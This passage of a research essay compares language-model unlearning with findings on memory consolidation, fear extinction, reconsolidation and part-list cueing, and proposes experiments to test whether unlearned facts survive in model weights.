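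Both brains and networks can also lose performance without losing memory. Stone (2007), in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, described an extreme case. Stone simulated the evolution of networks with 20 weights, giving more offspring to those that did well on 20 items after learning only ten of them. Within 20 generations, learning those ten also improved performance on the other ten, although no network had trained on them. Selection had put information about the untrained items into the starting weights, and a test before learning would have underestimated how much was there. In a control, Stone made all the inputs perpendicular so that learning one item could not affect another.

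### Two stores, replay and learning rates

The theory requires two stores that learn in different ways, but a transformer has one set of weights, and gradient descent changes all of them by the same rule. Attention and MLP layers retain knowledge differently because they compute different things. The context window is a separate store but a poor counterpart to the hippocampus, because clearing it removes everything in it at once, while damage to the hippocampus tends to spare older memories.

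An ordinary transformer has no mechanism for replaying its context into its weights. A developer can save conversations and train the model on them, or turn them into an adapter, as Suri and Manocha did.

Learning rates don't fit the comparison either, because pretraining is supposed to be the slow stage but can use higher rates than fine-tuning. In Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, the pretraining rate for the 7B model peaks at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and falls to $3 \times 10^{-5}$, while supervised fine-tuning starts at $2 \times 10^{-5}$. For the largest Llama 3 model, the pretraining rate peaked at $8 \times 10^{-5}$ but ended below the fine-tuning rate of $10^{-5}$.

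A pretraining step also averages over more text. Llama 2 used about 4 million tokens per step in pretraining and about 262,000 in fine-tuning. The peak learning rate in pretraining was 15 times as high and the batch about 15 times as large, so if steps were proportional to the average gradient, one token would have had about the same effect in both stages, though the optimizer complicates the comparison by rescaling each step. Pretraining is slow because it takes many steps through varied text, not because each step is small. A learning rate that starts high and then falls does resemble what McClelland and colleagues suggested for the young neocortex.

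The biggest difference is why knowledge survives. In the brain theory, an old memory survives the loss of the hippocampus because the brain rehearsed it, whereas an unlearned fact survives because unlearning changed something other than the stored fact. In Kodama and colleagues' small networks, gradient ascent made a network fail on a clause but hardly changed the weight pattern that encoded it. Unlearned knowledge can survive without rehearsal, although Li and colleagues found that rehearsal can contribute when the retain set is close to the forgotten subject.

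### Fear that comes back

Research on extinction offers a rival comparison. An experimenter teaches a rat to fear a tone by pairing it with a mild shock, then plays the tone without shocks until the rat stops reacting. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, describe three ways in which the fear can return:

- **Renewal:** The rat hears the tone somewhere other than the place where extinction happened.
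- **Spontaneous recovery:** Time passes. In one experiment, rats waited in their home cages for up to 14 days after extinction, and fear was greater after longer delays.
- **Reinstatement:** The rat receives shocks without the tone, then fears the tone again.

People who have had exposure therapy for a phobia can relapse in similar ways.

If the fear can return without any new pairing of tone and shock, extinction can't have erased it. The usual explanation is that the animal learns that the tone is now safe, and this new memory competes with the old one. But *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that the fear usually returns only in part, and that extinction also changes synapses in ways that look like weakening of the old connections. Extinction therefore seems to combine new learning with some unlearning.

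The brain may also rehearse the safety memory after extinction, whereas a language model does nothing comparable after unlearning. In *Replication study on the role of dopamine-dependent prefrontal reactivations*, Andres and colleagues (2024) found that a pattern of brain activity from extinction reappeared spontaneously afterwards, and that these reappearances predicted how well people retrieved the safety memory. FORRT's online replication entry, *Dopamine-dependent prefrontal reactivations explain long-term benefit of fear extinction*, classes the result as mixed because the effect appeared 90 minutes after extinction but not at 45 minutes, when the original study found it.

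### A formal model of the return of fear

Paskewitz and colleagues start from a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Each feature of a situation, such as a tone or the chamber itself, has a weight $w_i$. The animal's expectation of a shock, $\hat y$, and its learning are

$$\hat y = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i f_i w_i\Big), \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \lambda f_i\,(y - \hat y),$$

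where $f_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if not, $y$ is 1 if a shock comes and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. Fear increases with $\hat y$.

Suppose conditioning has given the tone a weight of 1, and extinction then takes place in a new chamber, whose weight is 0. Each time the tone sounds without a shock, both weights fall by the same amount, because both features are present. When the tone's weight has fallen to 0.5, the chamber's has fallen to −0.5, which makes the chamber a safety signal. The two weights now add up to an expected shock of zero, so there is no error to learn from, and learning stops with half of the old association intact.

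This explains renewal, because the tone alone still produces an expectation of 0.5 in any neutral place. It also explains reinstatement. With $\lambda = 0.3$, one shock in the extinction chamber without the tone raises the chamber's weight from −0.5 to −0.2, so the tone then produces an expectation of 0.3 there.

To explain spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues also assume that negative weights decay with time and positive ones do not. At the decay rate used in their simulations, 0.2% per time step, the chamber's weight shrinks from −0.5 to −0.07 in 1,000 steps, and the expectation returns to 0.43. An older experiment supports this assumption. After 35 days, animals feared a danger signal as much as they had after one day, but a safety signal reduced their fear less than before.

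The model also accounts for several ways of making extinction last. If the rat goes through extinction in a second neutral chamber, the first chamber's safety signal is absent, so fear returns and learning resumes. The tone's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and a third chamber lowers it to 0.125. In experiments, extinction in multiple contexts also reduces the return of fear.

The model explains other findings less well. It correctly predicts that presenting two extinguished cues together makes extinction more durable, but it also predicts that three should work even better, and an experiment found that three work less well than two. To explain some kinds of renewal, the model needs extra features that represent combinations of cue and place. With these features, it predicts faster extinction after a change of place, for which the evidence is mixed.

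### What the fear model implies for relearning

The learning rule is gradient descent in a linear network, so the model can also describe unlearning. Let the cues stand for facts and the chamber for whatever the forget texts have in common, such as their wording. Suppose $N$ cues go through extinction in the same chamber while $M$ other cues continue to predict shocks there, and training mixes them all evenly in small steps. If every cue starts at 1 and the chamber at 0, the weight left on each extinguished cue is

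$$\frac{N}{N + M + 1}.$$

If there are no other cues, this is 0.5 for one extinguished cue, as before, and 0.91 for ten. Training on each cue lowers the chamber's weight, so most of the change happens there and each cue's own association hardly weakens. Unlearning many similar facts together could therefore leave each of them more intact than unlearning it alone would.

Retraining $k$ of the ten cues in the same chamber then restores

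$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

of the original expectation for the rest. One retrained cue brings back half, and nine bring back 90%. This is the formula for relearning after a shared shift with $a = 0.5$, because a cue and its chamber each make up half of the input. A completely new cue would still produce no fear after this retraining, since the chamber's weight remains slightly negative. The return therefore depends on what the animal had learned earlier, and isn't just a general expectation of shocks in that chamber.

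The fear model thus fits held-out recovery better than complementary learning systems theory does. It also suggests why rewriting the forget questions in many ways made unlearning more durable in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. Varied wording, like extinction in several chambers, keeps the suppression from depending on a single safety signal.

The comparison fails for the passage of time, because a model's weights don't change in storage and an unlearned fact cannot return by itself. The comparison also fits some unlearning methods better than others. Extinction stops when the expected shock reaches zero, much as BLADE stops when the model is uncertain enough, whereas gradient ascent has no such stopping point. Both extinction and BLADE leave a great deal that can return.

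Changing the question is the closest equivalent to changing the chamber, and the evidence on whether it brings knowledge back is mixed. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, multi-hop questions usually recovered more of the knowledge than direct ones. But when Deeb and Roger used plain sentences to make models unlearn facts, accuracy on multiple-choice questions still fell, so a new format doesn't automatically restore the knowledge.

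### Reconsolidation

Some researchers think that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a short time, so the brain has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation. In 1968, James Misanin and colleagues found that an electroconvulsive shock affected a day-old fear memory only if the animal had just encountered the feared cue again. If a memory can change then, extinction training soon after a reminder might alter the original memory rather than add a competing one.

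*Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* describes a well-known 2010 human experiment by Schiller and colleagues. One group had extinction training ten minutes after a reminder of the fear, another had it six hours after the reminder, and a third had it without a reminder. The next day, fear returned in all but the ten-minute group.

Later replication attempts have often failed. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size* repeated an earlier study of 18 participants, measuring pupil size in 66 participants and skin conductance in 68. Fear returned equally with and without the reminder. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) could not repeat their own laboratory's finding that the drug propranolol reduces fear after a suitable reminder, although their control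 groups make the failure hard to interpret. Outside fear research, Science News' *Findings on wobbly memories questioned* reports a failure to repeat a 2003 result on typed number sequences.

An ordinary transformer has no equivalent process, so prompting a model to state a fact just before unlearning would not make the fact easier to remove.

### Free-lunch learning in people

Stone, Hunkin and Hornby (2001) taught people the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After a period of forgetting, they relearned some of the positions, and their memory for the others improved. Stone and Jupp explain that a control condition, in which people learned new material instead, produced less recovery, as their fourth theorem predicts. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more practice with a keyboard.

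Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Atkins (2001), in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?*, compared two families of memory model. Optimization models adjust their weights to perform well on a whole set of items, and predict that relearning some items will improve memory of the rest. Additive models store each item separately, on top of what is already there, and predict that relearning some items will harm memory of the rest. Atkins ran four additive models and a new study with people. The study's results broadly supported the additive models.

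The predictions diverge for the two items with inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A Hebbian network, one of the additive models that Atkins tested, stores an item by adding its input times its target to the weights. After the network stores both items, its output for the second is the correct target plus 0.6 times the first target, a squared error of 0.36. Storing the first item again doubles the interference and raises the error to 1.44. Gradient descent on the first item would instead adjust the weights only until the output for that item was correct.

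Language models learn by optimization, so they should show free-lunch learning whether or not people do. If Atkins is right about people, human memory and language models differ here. Complementary learning systems theory suggests a way to reconcile the human results, though nobody seems to have tested it. If the hippocampus stores a recently studied list, relearning some items should do little for the others. A keyboard layout, however, is partly a skill, so a system with overlapping storage may hold it.

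Stone and Jupp also derived two predictions about people: recovery should increase in proportion to how much they have forgotten and to the share of items they relearn. Testing these predictions would be better than testing only whether recovery occurs.

### When reminders hurt recall

In a related experiment, people study a list and then, instead of retraining, see some of its items as cues for recalling the rest. They usually recall fewer of the remaining items than people who get no cues. Lehmer and Bäuml (2018), in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, review three explanations. The cues may keep coming to mind and block the other items, they may cause the brain to inhibit those items, or they may disrupt the order in which the person had planned to recall the list.

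The effect can reverse when people have lost access to the context in which they learned the list. In one experiment, reminders of some items improved recall of the rest among participants told to forget the list after studying it, but impaired recall among those told to keep remembering it. Reminders also helped after an imagination task that changed people's state of mind, and after a delay of 48 hours instead of a few minutes. Lehmer and Bäuml suggest that the reminders bring back the original learning context, which then helps people retrieve the remaining items.

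This reversal depended on how people had studied. When they had linked the items closely together, reminders after a forget instruction or a long delay neither helped nor hurt recall. A benefit appeared only on a second test without the reminders, perhaps because the reminders had disrupted the order in which people planned to recall the items.

The improvement after a forget instruction resembles held-out recovery in that some forgotten items bring back others, but its proposed cause is a change in current brain activity, which wouldn't require repairing stored connections. The closer equivalent in a language model would be putting some of the unlearned facts in the prompt and asking about the rest. Stone and Jupp mention an experiment in which people recalled a row of words better when the cue words appeared in their original positions than when they appeared elsewhere. They note that ordinary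 network models have no obvious counterpart to this effect. A transformer could have one, because it processes the order of the words in its prompt.

### Looking for a memory trace in a network

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent in artificial networks, using four criteria from neuroscience. A trace should respond only to the target memory (specificity), reproduce the internal activity that goes with it (reactivation), produce the memory when added to a network without it (sufficiency), and erase the memory when removed (necessity).

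They turned these criteria into a least-squares problem for each weight matrix $W$. Let the columns of $X^+$ be the activations that enter the layer on the target material, and those of $X^-$ the activations on everything else. The trace $W^+$ should act like $W$ on the first set and do nothing on the second, so they minimize

$$\lVert (W^+ - W)X^+ \rVert^2 + \lVert W^+X^- \rVert^2,$$

which gives

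$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+\,(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{\dagger}, \qquad \Sigma^{\pm} = X^{\pm}X^{\pm\top}.$$

The symbol † means an inverse that leaves out directions with no activity. The erasure step subtracts $W^+$, or a fraction of it, from $W$. In a direction where the target material produces nine times as much squared activity as the rest, full subtraction removes 90% of the layer's response. Where the two produce equal amounts, it removes half. The subtraction is essentially a MEMIT edit that sets each layer's desired output for the target material to zero.

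The method took about two minutes on Llama-3.2-1B and the invented authors in TOFU, and used roughly a thirtieth of the computation of gradient-based unlearning. Kwon and colleagues measured verbatim memory on a scale where 0 matches a model that never learned the facts and 1 matches the original. Their method scored 0.028, while none of the gradient-based methods scored below 0.095. But its overall score was 0.82, compared with about 0.95 for the best gradient-based method. The edited model also responded to the forgotten text less like a model that had never seen it.

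The traces were largest in the query and key projections and in the MLP gates, which control how strongly each MLP neuron responds. Editing only these parts gave the same overall score as editing all the matrices, 0.82. Editing only the queries and keys gave 0.51, and editing everything except the queries, keys and gates gave 0.24. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the target memory is stored in the queries, keys and gates. Another explanation is that these parts select which stored information the model uses, so editing them blocks access to the target memory. Peng and colleagues found that the queries and keys in their small model held few of the stored sequences but helped retrieve them. A relearning test could help distinguish the two explanations, but the main results cover only the edited model's outputs and internal representations.

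Calling the result an engram is also a problem, because the word usually means the change that an experience left behind. Finding that change would require comparing the weights before and after learning. Kwon and colleagues instead treat the starting weights as zero, so $W$ includes everything from pretraining as well as the facts about the authors. When they used only the change from fine-tuning, the overall score fell from 0.82 to 0.45 and the verbatim score rose from 0.028 to 0.617. They attribute this to errors that build up because editing one layer changes the input to the next. They acknowledge that their method finds a part of the trained network that works separately, and does not reconstruct the change made by learning.

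### Experiments that could separate the comparisons

The comparisons lead to different expectations about language models. In the table, the description of consolidation comes from the 1995 theory, that of extinction from the fear model, and that of free-lunch learning after random damage from Stone and Jupp's linear networks.

| Experiment | Consolidation | Extinction | Free-lunch learning after random damage |
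|---|---|---|---|
| Teach two sets of facts equally well, one spread through pretraining and one in a block at the end, then unlearn both | More of the spread-out facts survive | No difference if the weights are equally strong | No difference if the facts overlap equally |
| Ask about unlearned facts in a new format, without retraining | No clear prediction | Some knowledge returns, but less after unlearning in several formats | Nothing returns |
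| Relearn 1, 3, 9 or more facts and test the rest | No clear prediction | Recovery rises steeply, then levels off | Recovery rises roughly in proportion to the number relearned |
| Give the retain set the same sentence patterns as the forget set | No clear prediction | Less of the unlearned knowledge survives | No clear prediction |

The third experiment would be the easiest, because researchers could repeat an existing relearning test with relearn sets of different sizes. They would need to train on each set until the model knew it equally well, because otherwise a larger set would also mean more training. They would also need a control model that never learned the facts.

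The last experiment follows from the formula for surviving weight. With ten extinguished cues, adding ten that still predict shocks lowers the weight left on each extinguished cue from 0.91 to 0.48. The chamber can no longer serve as a general safety signal, so more of the change has to occur in the weights of the individual cues. Consistent with this, extra shocks during extinction reduce renewal in rats. For a language model, the retain set would need to share the forget set's wording but not its subject, so that the model doesn't relearn the unwanted material.

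Part-list cueing suggests a test that needs no training. Researchers could put some unlearned facts in the prompt, ask about others that can't be inferred from them, and do the same with the original model. If these facts help only the unlearned model, the prompt has restored access to facts that the model's weights still hold. If they don't help, but fine-tuning on the same facts does, recovery probably requires a change to the weights.
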